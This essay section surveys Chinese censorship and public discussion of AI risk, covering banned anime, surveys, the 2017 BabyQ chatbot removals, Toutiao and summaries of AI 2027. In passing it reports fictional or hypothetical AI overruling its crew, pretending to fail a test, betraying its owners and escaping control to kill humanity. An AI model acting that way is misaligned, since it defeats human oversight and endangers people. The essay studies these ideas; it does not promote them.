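Artificial people had been on Chinese screens for decades before 2014. *Metropolis* and *Frankenstein* were well received in the big cities in the 1920s and 1930s, according to Xin Wang's *Sci-Fi Film Studies in Mainland China* (2021). In the 2010s foreign films faced an import quota and strict censorship, and KrASIA reports that many never opened in China or changed scenes so that they could. Films about murderous AI were still released. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a peacekeeping program decides that humanity is the obstacle to peace, and *Terminator Genisys*, in which a defence network sets out to destroy humanity, both opened in 2015. *Terminator Genisys* earned more in China than in the United States. If censors trimmed either film, they left the AI plot alone. Guangming Daily named *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved the human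 race, as an example of science fiction that had won Oscars.

The best counter-example comes from Japan. In June 2015 China's Ministry of Culture banned 38 anime and manga titles from distribution online and in print. *China Blacklists Attack on Titan, Death Note, 36 More Anime/Manga* (Ressler, 2015) lists them, including *Ergo Proxy*, in which a virus makes robots self-aware, and *Psycho-Pass*, in which an AI system scans citizens' minds for criminal intent. A Chinese official might well have disliked *Psycho-Pass* for depicting a state that rules by surveillance, and *15 Best Anime That Were Banned in Some Countries* (Verbitskiy, 2025) repeats a report that this was the reason for the ban.

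The ministry gave a different reason for the ban, objecting to series that "encourage juvenile delinquency, glorify violence and include sexual content", according to CBLDF's *China Bans Anime and Manga from the Internet* (2015). The list supports this, since it also includes *High School DxD*, *School Days* and other titles with no AI and plenty of sex or gore. South China Morning Post's *Forget Attack on Titan* describes the ban as part of a wider squeeze on foreign programmes that had already removed the American comedy *The Big Bang Theory* from streaming sites. Politics may have contributed to the ban on *Psycho-Pass*, but there is very little evidence that the ministry banned AI as a subject.

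| Work | What the machine does | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
| *China 2185* (1989) | A copied mind multiplies and founds a state online | Never printed; on a fan site in 2014 |
| *Psycho-Pass* (Japan) | Scans citizens' minds for criminal intent | Blacklisted in 2015 |
| *驱魔* (2017) | Decides to eliminate humanity | Printed; recommended in a ministry's newspaper |
| *人之彼岸* (2017) | Replaces or imitates people close to the characters | Printed |
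| *The Wandering Earth* (2019) | Abandons the Earth and overrules its crew | Released by a state company; won a top prize |

### Why a distant setting helps

People in the trade often say that a story is easier to approve if it is set far away or far in the future, and most of these cases fit. Censors look for real people, offices and events, and specific detail likewise made a WeChat article more likely to be removed. MOSS answers to a world government some decades from now, so a machine failure there would not implicate a Chinese ministry. Silk observes in *The Wandering Earth* that the film touches only lightly on the Earth's politics. Han Song's ship sails on a sea that is on no map, and Hollywood's killer programs are almost always American.

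A distant setting protects a story by removing its connection to Chinese politics, so it helps little when the story keeps that connection or offends on other grounds. Two works in the table show this. *China 2185* is set two centuries from now, but it includes Mao's body, Tiananmen Square and a Chinese leader who must put down an uprising, so the future date gives it little protection. *Psycho-Pass* is set in a future Japan and was still blacklisted.

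### Liu Cixin on the wheat that tamed the farmer

Liu gave his own opinion of rule by AI in October 2018, at a private event held by IDG Capital, an investment firm that had made him its "chief imagination officer". He borrowed Harari's claim in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated people, since farmers water it, weed it and spend their lives helping it multiply without noticing that it controls them. He said AI's control over humans may already have quietly begun. Huanqiu, the website of *Global Times*, put this remark in its headline.

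He thought real AI was still a long way off. He said a real AI would be able to pass the Turing test and pretend to fail it, which is nearly what Jiang Xiaoyuan had said in 2015. AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie didn't impress him. He said a truly intelligent machine would have lost, flown into a rage and hit Ke over the head with the board.

Liu also thought people worried about the wrong thing. He expected society to carry on even if machines took everyone's jobs and mobs smashed computers, because such upheavals have happened many times. He was more afraid of the future others called bright, in which machines do nearly all the work and everybody lives in comfort, because it would completely change the economic and political system. He was also alarmed that machines were taking over data analysis in scientific research.

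The wheat comparison shows how people can become dependent without deciding to, but it is less useful as a guide to danger. Wheat has no plans and needs living farmers, so its "control" could never include getting rid of them. An AI that could run its own power stations would not need people. Liu wasn't much troubled by extinction in any case. He told the investors that the end of humanity need not be a tragedy in science fiction, any more than it is tragic when a couple who have been happy all their lives die at a hundred.

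### Xu Yingjin's complaint about films

In August 2022, Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in the journal *探索与争鸣* that science fiction films had given the public both false hopes for AI and an "unnecessary panic" about it.

He blamed the demands of drama. A film needs characters the audience can feel for, and science fiction ought to explain some science. In *Jurassic Park* a scientist can explain how to repair dinosaur genes with amphibian ones, but no audience would sit through five minutes on convolutional neural networks. Screenwriters therefore leave out the science and portray the program as a person.

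Xu found three errors that result from this. First, AI on screen usually has a human body, whereas most real AI is software. Second, it easily talks and feels like a human being, as in *Her*, where a man falls in love with his operating system. Third, it has a "God's eye" view of everything, which it uses to oppress people. His main example of the last error is VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, which calculates that some humans must die to protect the rest. Xu replied that this calculation is crude because it counts people only as consumers of resources and ignores that they also produce things and that ageing populations shrink. He added that no AI could exceed the limits of human knowledge, since people have to supply its picture of the world.

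He is right about the bodies, and right that people can't learn how hard fluency is to achieve by watching a fluent robot in a film. But his criticism of VIKI supports the warning he wants to dismiss. The program told to lower carbon dioxide readings is also a powerful machine acting on a crude calculation, and its mistakes would still be dangerous. The limit he set on machines was already doubtful, because AlphaGo had played moves that Go teachers forbid. His remarks on language became outdated even faster. He wrote that a chatbot prepared to discuss the weather couldn't be expected to discuss philosophy, and ChatGPT appeared three months later.

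Xu believed that the errors had spread from films to the news. He complained that reporters had treated AlphaGo's win as a victory of machines over humanity, and recalled the live broadcast of Ke Jie's match as theatre, although the censors had kept it off Chinese platforms. He thought campaigners against "killer robots" had picked up their fears from films like *Oblivion*, and that in reality commanders would still choose where a drone flew and what it could attack. He couldn't imagine any organisation wanting a weapon system wholly outside human control. Probably none would, but the worry is that somebody might build one by accident.

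All the films Xu criticised were foreign. He didn't mention MOSS, which has no human body or feelings, so only the "God's eye" error applies to it. He also admitted that the films had made AI famous and indirectly helped it win commercial and government support, which gives officials one more reason to tolerate such films. He proposed that film-makers learn from AI specialists and that specialists help write the scripts, and he didn't call for any bans.

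### Bilibili

Bilibili's large animated adaptation of Liu's *Three-Body* novels began in December 2022. It features the sophon, a computer that an alien civilisation folds into a single proton and sends to spy on humanity and sabotage its physics research. The sophon threatens human survival but obeys its makers perfectly, so it is a weapon rather than an AI out of control.

Documentary videos are much harder to trace than articles. Search engines index text rather than speech, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer excluded WeChat posts containing only audio, video or images from their sample. The one clear case before 2023 is the Tsinghua student's 2020 film, titled in English "Deepfake? Human–machine love affairs? Are you ready for the AI era?" Judging by its title, the film is about faked videos and romance with machines, which are much closer to Hao Jingfang's stories than to MOSS. The student's two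 interviewees worked at Megvii, which had caused an online outcry in 2018 with a system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions.

The WeChat article that praised the film concluded that, with Generation Z discussing AI ethics, perfect rules for governing AI were within reach. Mao and Shi-Kupfer considered this too optimistic, but they also describe the film as popular. Bilibili's counter shows cumulative views, so the number of people who watched it in 2020 is uncertain. The film is evidence that young Chinese viewers would watch a discussion of AI ethics and that researchers from a leading company would take part in one on camera. It provides no evidence about discussion of extinction, and one video can't establish whether Bilibili was more or less open to that subject than Zhihu or WeChat.

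## How much AI talk concerned jobs, growth and national strength

Two groups of researchers have measured the topics of Chinese discussion about AI. One used a program to sort 140,000 articles, and the other read 767 posts. The large audiences for Urban's essay, Hawking's lecture and *The Wandering Earth* don't show how much of that discussion concerned machines escaping control.

### WeChat and the *People's Daily* website

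Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, collected articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. The articles came from *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Party's main newspaper, and from WeChat public accounts. The researchers expected writers on WeChat to challenge the official view.

The researchers combined their own reading with a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur in the same articles, such as "financing", "valuation" and "start-up". They then decided what to call each group, or topic. The program gives each article a share of every topic, and the shares add up to one. A report on a robot factory might be 0.5 about investment, 0.3 about manufacturing and 0.2 about schools. If the researchers had placed the first two topics in an economic frame, which presents AI mainly as a matter of business, the report would count as 0.8 economic.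 To measure tone, they divided the number of positive words by the number of negative words plus one, so 20 positive and four negative words give a score of 4.

Discussion of AI on WeChat was "surprisingly similar" to that on *People's Daily Online*. Government agencies and technology companies dominated the WeChat discussion, which was mostly about AI's economic potential. Its tone was strongly positive, with little critical debate. On *People's Daily Online*, the researchers found no prevalent topic that fit a frame for social and ethical questions.

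This is strong evidence of what most of the articles discussed, but it could miss rarer subjects. The most detailed models had 80 topics, so an average topic took up 1.25 percent of the text, equivalent to 1,750 of the 140,000 articles. A few hundred articles on human extinction could be grouped into a larger topic about robots or scientists. The researchers also removed rare words before running the program, possibly including terms such as 超级智能 (superintelligence). Harari's interview with *People's Daily Online* shows that the site sometimes gave space to people who worried about AI. But the four years included both AlphaGo matches and Hawking's lecture in Beijing, and the articles they prompted were not enough to change the overall picture.

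Counting articles also gives more weight to whoever publishes most. A technology company has a reason to write about every product and partnership, whereas Song-Chun Zhu made his whole case in one essay of 40,000 characters. The shares measure what accounts published, which may differ a good deal from what people read.

### Posts about ethics

Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", terms more likely to appear in worried posts. The searches covered everything up to the end of 2020 and returned 1,173 WeChat posts and 1,123 Zhihu threads. After removing duplicates, advertisements for books and events, purely factual news and very short answers, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts (three answers to each of 124 questions). For each one they recorded the type of author, any foreign sources, whether it presented AI as a risk or an opportunity,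 the reasons and any recommendations. They compared their judgements on 20 listings from each platform and then seem to have coded one platform each, so small differences between WeChat and Zhihu may be differences between the two readers.

On Zhihu, 38.7 percent of posts stressed risk and 19.4 percent stressed benefits. On WeChat, 27.1 percent of articles stressed risk and 7.1 percent stressed benefits, while the largest group called AI a double-edged sword or otherwise gave both sides. Both sets are far more negative than the articles that Zeng and colleagues collected, mainly because product announcements rarely use the phrase "AI ethics". Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47.1 percent of the WeChat articles, and members of the general public wrote 65.3 percent of the Zhihu posts. Government bodies and party-state media wrote 6.1 percent of the WeChat articles. Together with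 affiliated authors, they wrote less than 1 percent of the Zhihu posts.

| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and legal liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

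The Zhihu column adds up to little more than half, so comparing the order of concerns on each platform is safer than comparing their percentages. Most writing about extreme risk falls under "humanity", but that heading also covers the worry that AI will isolate people or take the human touch out of nursing and teaching, so its figure is too high for extreme risk alone. However, some Zhihu users who worried about autonomy had in mind a self-conscious strong AI that manipulates people, which is also an extreme risk. A fair guess is that extreme risk made up about a tenth of stated concerns on Zhihu and somewhat less on WeChat.

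Fear of AI surpassing and threatening humanity was most common on Zhihu before 2018. Users there often took examples from films and television, such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. WeChat authors were more likely to cite books, often Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Harari's *Homo Deus*.

The search terms distort these shares in two directions. The sample undercounts writing about extreme risk because it misses anything on the singularity, the AI threat theory or loss of control that didn't use the word "ethics" or "morality", as well as purely factual reports of warnings by Hawking or Musk. It also leaves out nearly all the writing about investment, factories and new products, so a tenth of the concerns in posts about ethics must be a much smaller share of all Chinese writing about AI. Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention another gap, since people who discussed facial recognition or recommendation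 algorithms often didn't call them AI.

### What people said when somebody asked

Posts show which subjects people raise for themselves. A survey can show what they think about a subject they never write about.

In November 2017, six months after Ke Jie's defeat, researchers surveyed 738 mainland residents through Sojump, an online panel with more than 2.6 million members. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statements about AI's benefits averaged 3.90 and those about its risks 3.22, slightly above neutral. Two of the four risk statements were that AI would threaten human society and that it would challenge society's continuity. A third was only that AI would change people's standard of living, which an optimist could also accept, so the average doesn't measure fear of extinction. Statements in favor of steering AI through policies and agreements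 averaged 4.01, and one of them called for an international treaty.

Between May and July 2021, Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid answers to a questionnaire on strong AI, which they defined as AI with human-level ability in all respects or beyond. Among the respondents, 77.13 percent thought people should develop it and 68.41 percent thought it posed a risk to human existence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. Asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents most often wrote that such an AI would be uncontrollable, and some wrote that it would destroy humanity. Yet about 69 percent expected strong AI to be able to coexist harmoniously with people.

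The respondents were far from typical. The researchers spread the questionnaire partly through their own contacts on WeChat, and 29 percent of those who answered were AI scholars or developers. People outside AI were more likely than these specialists to see a risk to human existence. But 72 percent of the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies saw one, slightly more than in the sample as a whole. The researchers also didn't ask how large the risk was, so the same answer could mean even odds or one in a million.

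The 2019 World Risk Poll had a much better sample, with more than 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China, and its result appears to be the opposite. Only 9 percent of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to do mostly harm in the next 20 years. Jeff Ding, who discusses the poll in *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, adds that about 20 percent said they didn't know and that the interviewers did not work in Xinjiang or Tibet.

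The two results are compatible, because the same person could expect the machines of the next 20 years to be useful and a later superintelligence to be deadly. Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents didn't expect strong AI within ten years, and many thought it more likely after 2050. Optimism about the near future continued after 2022. In the Jamestown Foundation's 2024 survey *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 80 percent of students agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

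### Machines and work

Writers who use the jobs frame ask who gains from AI and who loses. In Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample, 16.4 percent of Zhihu posts were mainly about AI and labour, compared with 4 percent on WeChat. This is probably because Zhihu's users were often employees who might lose their jobs, while WeChat's authors were often professors.

One Zhihu user accepted that AI benefits humanity as a whole but asked whether people who lost their jobs to robots would have higher incomes. Others weighed the losses against social progress or hoped that machines would free people from tedious work. Few demanded anything of the government. Zhihu users most often advised people to adapt, and one recommended learning some programming, on the principle of knowing yourself and your enemy.

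According to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI already affects people's lives and work. The best known describes delivery riders "trapped in the system", hurrying to meet times set by a platform's algorithm. A rider may feel unable to reach anyone who controls the algorithm, but the company can change it whenever it likes. Because the harm in a case like this comes from the company's choices, the writer has no reason to ask whether the company could lose control.

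Marxist writers asked why a machine that saves labour should make workers poorer. Mao and Shi-Kupfer translate a Zhihu user's argument that capitalists would hold AI back to a level "not too high or too low", because workers without wages can't buy anything. Without capitalists, the user wrote, everyone would own the machines, wage labour would end, and the management could be elected or "run directly by artificial intelligence". The user saw no danger in giving a machine the power to run an economy.

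Liu Haijun (刘海军, 2021), a professor at Tianjin Normal University's School of Marxism, described three paradoxes of AI in the journal *马克思主义研究*. He argued that AI raises productivity but makes workers useless, creates wealth but widens the gap between rich and poor, and strengthens people's mastery of nature but might replace or destroy them. On the first paradox, he cited an estimate that AI would affect nearly 77 percent of China's workforce within 20 years. On the third, he discussed the warnings of Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and others at length, and noted that Chinese scholars had expressed similar fears.

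He traced all three paradoxes to private ownership. He wrote that capitalists racing for profit don't consider workers, society or even their own class, so the probability of losing control of the technology tends towards infinity. A probability can't exceed one, but his point about competition, which Urban had made in 2015, is sound.

Liu Haijun then weakened his own argument by writing that a robot has no consciousness or interests, so only robots that people use and control can threaten humanity. But he had just said that competition makes people lose control, in which case nobody controls the machine that does the damage. His remedy, public ownership, has the same weakness as Yuan's Marxist account, because a single country that adopted it would still face machines built elsewhere. Kai-Fu Lee's tax on AI companies has this weakness too, though Lee did not intend it as protection against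 extinction.

### The fear of falling behind

When AI is discussed as a national competition, the main danger is that another country will develop it first. Liu Haijun's article begins by calling AI the commanding height of global technological competition and a new engine of growth, and mentions extinction only afterwards. Tan's 2018 lecture to Chinese legislators was similar. He asked them to consider how to choose "the Chinese path" in a historic wave of AI development, and ended with China's position, its problems and his suggestions for solving them.

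For people who see AI as a powerful weapon or a source of wealth, a warning that it may become dangerous is a reason to develop it faster. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian made this argument in reply to Jiang Xiaoyuan in 2017. This view treats a country's AI as something the country will always own, so the possibility of losing control of it doesn't come up.

Companies had reasons to write in the same terms. Drawing on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, Meng (2023) concluded in *This is China's Sputnik moment* that the Chinese state, which seeks development, and international capital had converged in how they talk about AI, even though the politics of AI worked out unevenly in practice. This helps to explain why WeChat resembled *People's Daily Online*. Companies and agencies dominated the discussion, and both stood to gain if readers associated AI with national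 progress, so they didn't need instructions from a propaganda department to produce similar articles.

Talk of national rivalry seems to have been less common among ordinary users than in policy documents and company accounts. *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024) compares 40,618 comments on Chinese social platforms from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with 73,775 from afterwards. The launch drew attention to competition between countries and increased enthusiasm and fear. Five percent of the WeChat articles that Mao and Shi-Kupfer read were about military uses of AI, a topic Zhihu users hardly discussed.

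### Did these subjects crowd out extinction?

Talk of growth and rivalry may have drawn people away from writing about extinction. The timing gives this idea some support. In July 2017 the State Council published its plan for China to lead the world in AI, and fear of machines surpassing people was most common on Zhihu before 2018.

But other risks became more prominent in posts about ethics. In 2017 the Tencent Research Institute, a think tank run by WeChat's owner, began publishing many articles about ethical problems and introduced European rules to Chinese readers. By 2020 academics were writing many papers on who is responsible when a medical AI misdiagnoses a patient. If enthusiasm for growth had been driving out worry, it should have driven out these worries too. A simpler explanation is that the excitement over AlphaGo faded while faulty diagnoses and leaked data became real problems.

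The Sojump survey also asked how often people followed AI on television, in newspapers, on WeChat and on Weibo. People who followed it more often on television or WeChat saw more benefits in AI, while those who followed it more often in newspapers saw fewer. None of the four media had a measurable connection with how much risk people saw. The best predictor of perceived risk was the belief that AI would affect one's own safety, life or work. An increase of one standard deviation in that belief went with about half a standard deviation more perceived risk. This suggests that cheerful coverage did not replace fear, since heavy users of television and WeChat would then have seen less risk. But a single survey can't settle what caused what, and this one took place when the national plan was only four months old.

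Extinction was also a minority subject in countries without a ruling party promoting growth, which is stronger evidence against the idea that talk of growth crowded out talk of risk. Research that Mao and Shi-Kupfer summarise found that English-language media also concentrated on AI's economic impact. Between November 2020 and November 2022, Swiss, German, British and American newspapers framed AI mainly in terms of progress and economic consequences, and gave ethics little space. English-language news associated AI more closely with danger after ChatGPT appeared, when coverage grew tenfold within six months. *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo* (2020) reports that Chinese newspapers were calmer about AlphaGo than American ones, so the countries may have differed somewhat.

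Discussions of job losses sometimes also raised the risk of human extinction. Liu Haijun used job losses to introduce a long discussion of extinction in a Marxist journal, and Jiang Xiaoyuan told his Shanghai audience that mass unemployment might end with AI destroying humanity. Editors may have found such warnings easier to accept in articles about ownership or employment, both established subjects in Chinese scholarship.

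Talk of jobs, growth and national strength probably crowded out some discussion of superintelligence risk on news sites and company accounts, because editors have limited space and companies want customers. There is little sign of this on Zhihu, where new threads don't displace old ones. Answers from Zeng and Sun's respondents suggest that many educated people accepted that AI might end humanity but expected this to happen, if at all, long after their careers ended. People seldom write about a danger they think is that distant, regardless of news coverage.

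Many others found AI too stupid to be frightening. In January 2021 a humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers published a collection of AI failures, which ChinAI translated. Its title plays on 人工智障, roughly "artificial challenged intelligence", a pun on the Chinese for AI. In one picture, a system for catching traffic offenders identifies a face in a bus advertisement as a suspect. In another, a school's new facial recognition system labels a dog as a stranger and, according to the caption, blacklists it. The WeChat version had more than 100,000 views. Such mockery was still common after the top leadership had spoken about extreme risk. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 Weibo posts from August 2023 to January 2025 and found that institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users mainly used satire.

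## AI topics that were politically sensitive

Chinese users could freely mock an AI's mistakes unless those mistakes concerned the Communist Party. In the summer of 2017, two chatbots on Tencent's messaging service QQ gave answers that criticised the Party, and Tencent took both offline. There are no reports of anyone taking down an essay or lecture about the end of humanity.

### BabyQ and XiaoBing

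Tencent added two chatbots to QQ, which had more than 800 million users, in March 2017. BabyQ, a cartoon penguin, came from the Beijing company Turing Robot, and XiaoBing (小冰, "Little Ice"), a cartoon girl, came from Microsoft. They chatted about the weather and horoscopes. According to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*, the state agency China News Service said in April that they were very popular but "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack".

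Users posted screenshots of politically sensitive answers from the chatbots BabyQ and XiaoBing. When one user asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, it answered no. When another typed "Long live the Communist Party!", it replied, "Do you think such a corrupt and useless political system can live long?", as translated in Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017). Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* adds that BabyQ called for democracy and defined a patriot as someone who still wants to be Chinese despite corrupt officials, higher taxes and growing oppression. XiaoBing told users that its "China dream", Xi Jinping's phrase for making the nation strong, was to go to America.

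By Wednesday 2 August BabyQ had disappeared from QQ. XiaoBing remained, and avoided a question about patriotism by saying that it was having its period and wanted a rest. *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017), a *Financial Times* report carried by BusinessLIVE, gives these details and also describes a test bot on Turing Robot's website that said no when asked if it loved the Party. The test bot's answer makes the screenshots more believable, though Reuters could not verify the harshest of them. Tencent then removed XiaoBing too. When Reuters tried Turing Robot's website on Friday, the bot suggested changing the subject. It also avoided questions about Taiwan and about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate who had died in July. XiaoBing still ran on WeChat, where it said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics.

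Tencent told reporters that independent companies supplied the bots and that it had taken them offline for adjustments, but wouldn't say why. In *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, Coco Liu reported that Turing Robot said it didn't know about the removal. She could not tell whether Tencent had censored itself or followed an order. Microsoft and the internet regulator did not respond to Reuters. Radio Free Asia mentions unconfirmed online reports that the internet police had summoned the programmers to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning. A Party congress was due that autumn, which gave Tencent a reason to be careful even without an order.

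The bots probably learned to make politically sensitive remarks from the people who talked to them. This was loss of control on a very small scale, because the developers couldn't predict what their systems would say. Chen Zifu had worried in 2015 that nobody could control which human values a machine would absorb, and BabyQ had absorbed some that were politically risky for its owners. But the developers could still switch it off, and it didn't endanger humanity.

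Reporters compared BabyQ and XiaoBing with a pair of bots that Facebook had shut down in July after they developed their own language. In China, Song-Chun Zhu heard two radio presenters describe the Facebook bots as a superintelligence stopped just in time. This story was far more frightening than a chatbot's rude remarks, yet there is no report that anyone punished the presenters. People could also discuss the removal of BabyQ and XiaoBing. *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room* (Goldkorn, 2017) cites a report on the suspension by the Chinese news site Sina, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer found Zhihu users sharing screenshots of racist or sexist remarks by XiaoBing and Microsoft's English-language bot Tay.

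### Toutiao and control over the news

A month before the bots disappeared, *People's Daily* had begun to complain about a different kind of AI, the recommendation algorithms of the news app Toutiao (今日头条, "Today's Headlines"). Toutiao had 120 million daily users, and its algorithms chose each reader's articles based on their previous clicks. Laskai reports in *Arguing with Robots* that a friend said the app's biggest appeal was keeping out the "brainwashing media", meaning state media. Toutiao's founder, Zhang Yiming, had provoked the authorities further in December 2016 by telling the magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company and so had no need to educate people. He described his job as "increasing distribution efficiency and satisfying users' demand for information" (translated by TechNode, 2017).

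On 6 July 2017 Lu Hong, a *People's Daily* commentator, wrote that algorithms must not hijack the news (translated in China Media Project, 2017). He argued that people click on horrific stories out of instinct, that instinct is not intelligence, and that an app that only follows clicks shows readers less and less of the world. He told traditional media not to become "slaves to algorithms and technology". The project's director, David Bandurski, suspected another motive. The Party expects the media to guide public opinion, which is harder when an app lets readers skip the Party's messages.

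The newspaper's website began a series on the subject on 18 September. In the first article, a writer using the name Yu Sheng, probably a pseudonym, attacked Toutiao by name for clickbait and pictures of scantily dressed models. Yu complained that the robot's only standard was whether an article would attract users, and recommended replacing it with a good editor.

This resembles the first step in the superintelligence argument. Like the program told to lower carbon dioxide readings, Toutiao's algorithm optimized a simple measure and ignored everything else its critics cared about. But the algorithm was doing what its owner wanted, and the Party, which had lost some control over Toutiao, could regain it by punishing the company. Neither commentator imagined a machine that nobody could correct, and Lu thought AI was still incapable of the "non-linear thinking" that makes people human.

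That September, Toutiao tried to placate the regulators by showing propaganda officials a database for detecting and suppressing rumours, which Laskai says was 80 percent accurate. But in April 2018 the media regulator ordered the closure of Neihan Duanzi, a joke app with 17 million users that belonged to the same company, ByteDance, and Toutiao itself had to leave the app stores for up to three weeks, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). Zhang apologised the next day, saying the company had been slow to build a filtering system that would let through only "positive information", as quoted in Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018). He also wrote that the product had failed to implement public opinion guidance, the duty he had disclaimed 16 months earlier.

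The closure is weaker evidence of political sensitivity than the commentaries, because the immediate offence was vulgarity. Concern about algorithms outlasted the scandal. In August 2021 the Party's Publicity Department and other agencies called for "comprehensive governance" of online recommendations to stop "erroneous content" from spreading, according to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021).

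Officials treated other AI companies very differently. Laskai notes that the government gave data and contracts to face and speech recognition companies, whose products helped it watch people.

### Cameras in the classroom

Chinese users criticised surveillance in schools, and sometimes got results. In 2018 a Hangzhou high school installed a system that told teachers how well their pupils were concentrating. Comments on Zhihu were uniformly critical, according to Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019). One user wrote that the smile on a circus monkey is a grimace of fear. When pupils elsewhere asked why their teachers were collecting facial data, someone replied that the principal probably wanted to make his career look better. Weibo users compared a similar system from the company Hanwang to George Orwell's *1984*, under a hashtag that translates roughly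 as "thank God I've already graduated" and had more than 23 million views.

The outcry over Megvii, the company whose researchers later appeared in the Bilibili film, began at the start of September 2019. (Mao and Shi-Kupfer date it to 2018, but the news reports are from 2019.) A photo of a product demonstration spread online. It showed software that counted how often pupils raised their hands and judged from their faces whether they were paying attention. The writer Chu Hanchen said that history would never recognise a company that wanted to take away the feelings of hundreds of millions of teenagers. Zhao Runhua (2019) reports in *AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo* that The Intellectual, which had published Hawking's Beijing lecture, reposted the remark. Megvii replied on Weibo that the photo showed only a demonstration, and switched off comments.

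Yicai Global's *Chinese Ministry Recommends Caution After Facial Recognition Enters Classrooms* reports that Megvii had also supplied China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing. The university had installed face recognition at its gates and dormitories, and in two classrooms the system tracked attendance and attention. On 5 September, Lei Chaozi, an education ministry official, told *The Paper* that the government would "curb and regulate" the technology in schools. He cited the Nanjing controversy and advised schools to collect as little data as possible, according to The China Project's *China to curb facial recognition technology in schools*. An opinion article in China Daily called recording students' expressions in real time "unacceptable".

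The ministry also issued guidelines requiring education apps to register. Mao and Shi-Kupfer present them as a response to the outcry over Megvii. But the guidelines cover every kind of education app and appeared within days of the photo, so the ministry had probably started drafting them earlier. Lei's promise was more clearly a result of the criticism.

These schools were public institutions, so people could criticise the state's use of AI when the target was a principal or a university. Criticism of the police or of national surveillance was much rarer. In the WeChat posts that Mao and Shi-Kupfer read, most examples of biased AI were foreign, such as a recruiting program at Amazon that favoured men. The only Chinese examples concerned companies that charged some customers more than others. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also note that the laws and investigations China used to rein in its technology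 companies from 2020 did not limit the government's own use of AI.

### What investigative reporters left alone

Chinese journalists harshly criticized algorithms in the same years. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024) examines 23 investigations published on WeChat between January 2019 and May 2023. Nearly all were critical, describing algorithms that invaded people's lives and controlled parts of them. For one story, a reporter ordered taxis from the same place at the same time on different phones. In five of 12 tests, the app quoted a higher price on iPhones than on Android phones, though the difference was often less than half a yuan.

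The 2020 investigation of delivery riders "trapped in the system" led two large platforms to promise to adjust their software, even though most of the engineers the reporter contacted there had refused to talk to her.

Ji and colleagues found that news coverage contained "barely any examination" of how public bodies used AI. Journalists tended to present the state as a protector that would discipline companies. One welcomed the national rules on recommendation algorithms of March 2022 and noted that popular apps had soon added a button to switch recommendations off. The State Council's 2017 plan had told the media to publicise AI's progress, but that instruction can't fully explain the pattern, since reporters ignored it when they wrote about private companies.

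Ji and colleagues collected articles that still appeared prominently in WeChat's search results, so their sample excludes any that censors had deleted. It also excludes state media. An investigation of police software might be missing because nobody wrote it or because it was deleted. Either way, readers could easily find strong criticism of a delivery company's algorithm but very little about the state's algorithms.

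### The test of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that escape control and, in one of two endings, kill everyone with a biological weapon. It also describes Chinese spies stealing an American model, a Chinese AI that betrays its owners, and a coup against the Party. Chinese writers who summarised it in April 2025 had to decide what to keep, and their choices show which half of the story seemed riskier to repeat. Those choices can't show what was possible before 2023, because by 2025 the top leadership had spoken about extreme risk.

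AI Era's article appeared on WeChat within a day and then on Sina Finance and *The Paper*. It covered the AI predictions but left out the politics, and its timeline omitted every event involving China. According to its headline, superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into NPCs, the background characters in a video game. The timeline ended with humans having a few months left to control their own future, and the article also mentioned Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

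| Where it appeared | Views | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Era's article on three platforms | Unknown | Everything about China in the timeline |
| Zhihu thread | 155,480 | Little; users argued openly about China and America |
| Bilibili, subtitled interview with Kokotajlo | 844 | Everything after the first four parts, including "Race with China" and "Misalignment" |
| Bilibili, walkthrough of the scenario | 105 | Protests against the Chinese government; the ending in which humanity dies |
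| Programmers' site Juejin, "a science fiction article" | 24 | Little; it even mentioned Taiwan |

There is no record of anyone ordering the cuts, and the English original stayed accessible in mainland China. Writers and editors probably made the cuts themselves, as Duff concluded about the larger set of essays, but they may not all have decided independently. Several writers gave the same wrong length for the document, 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests they copied from one another.

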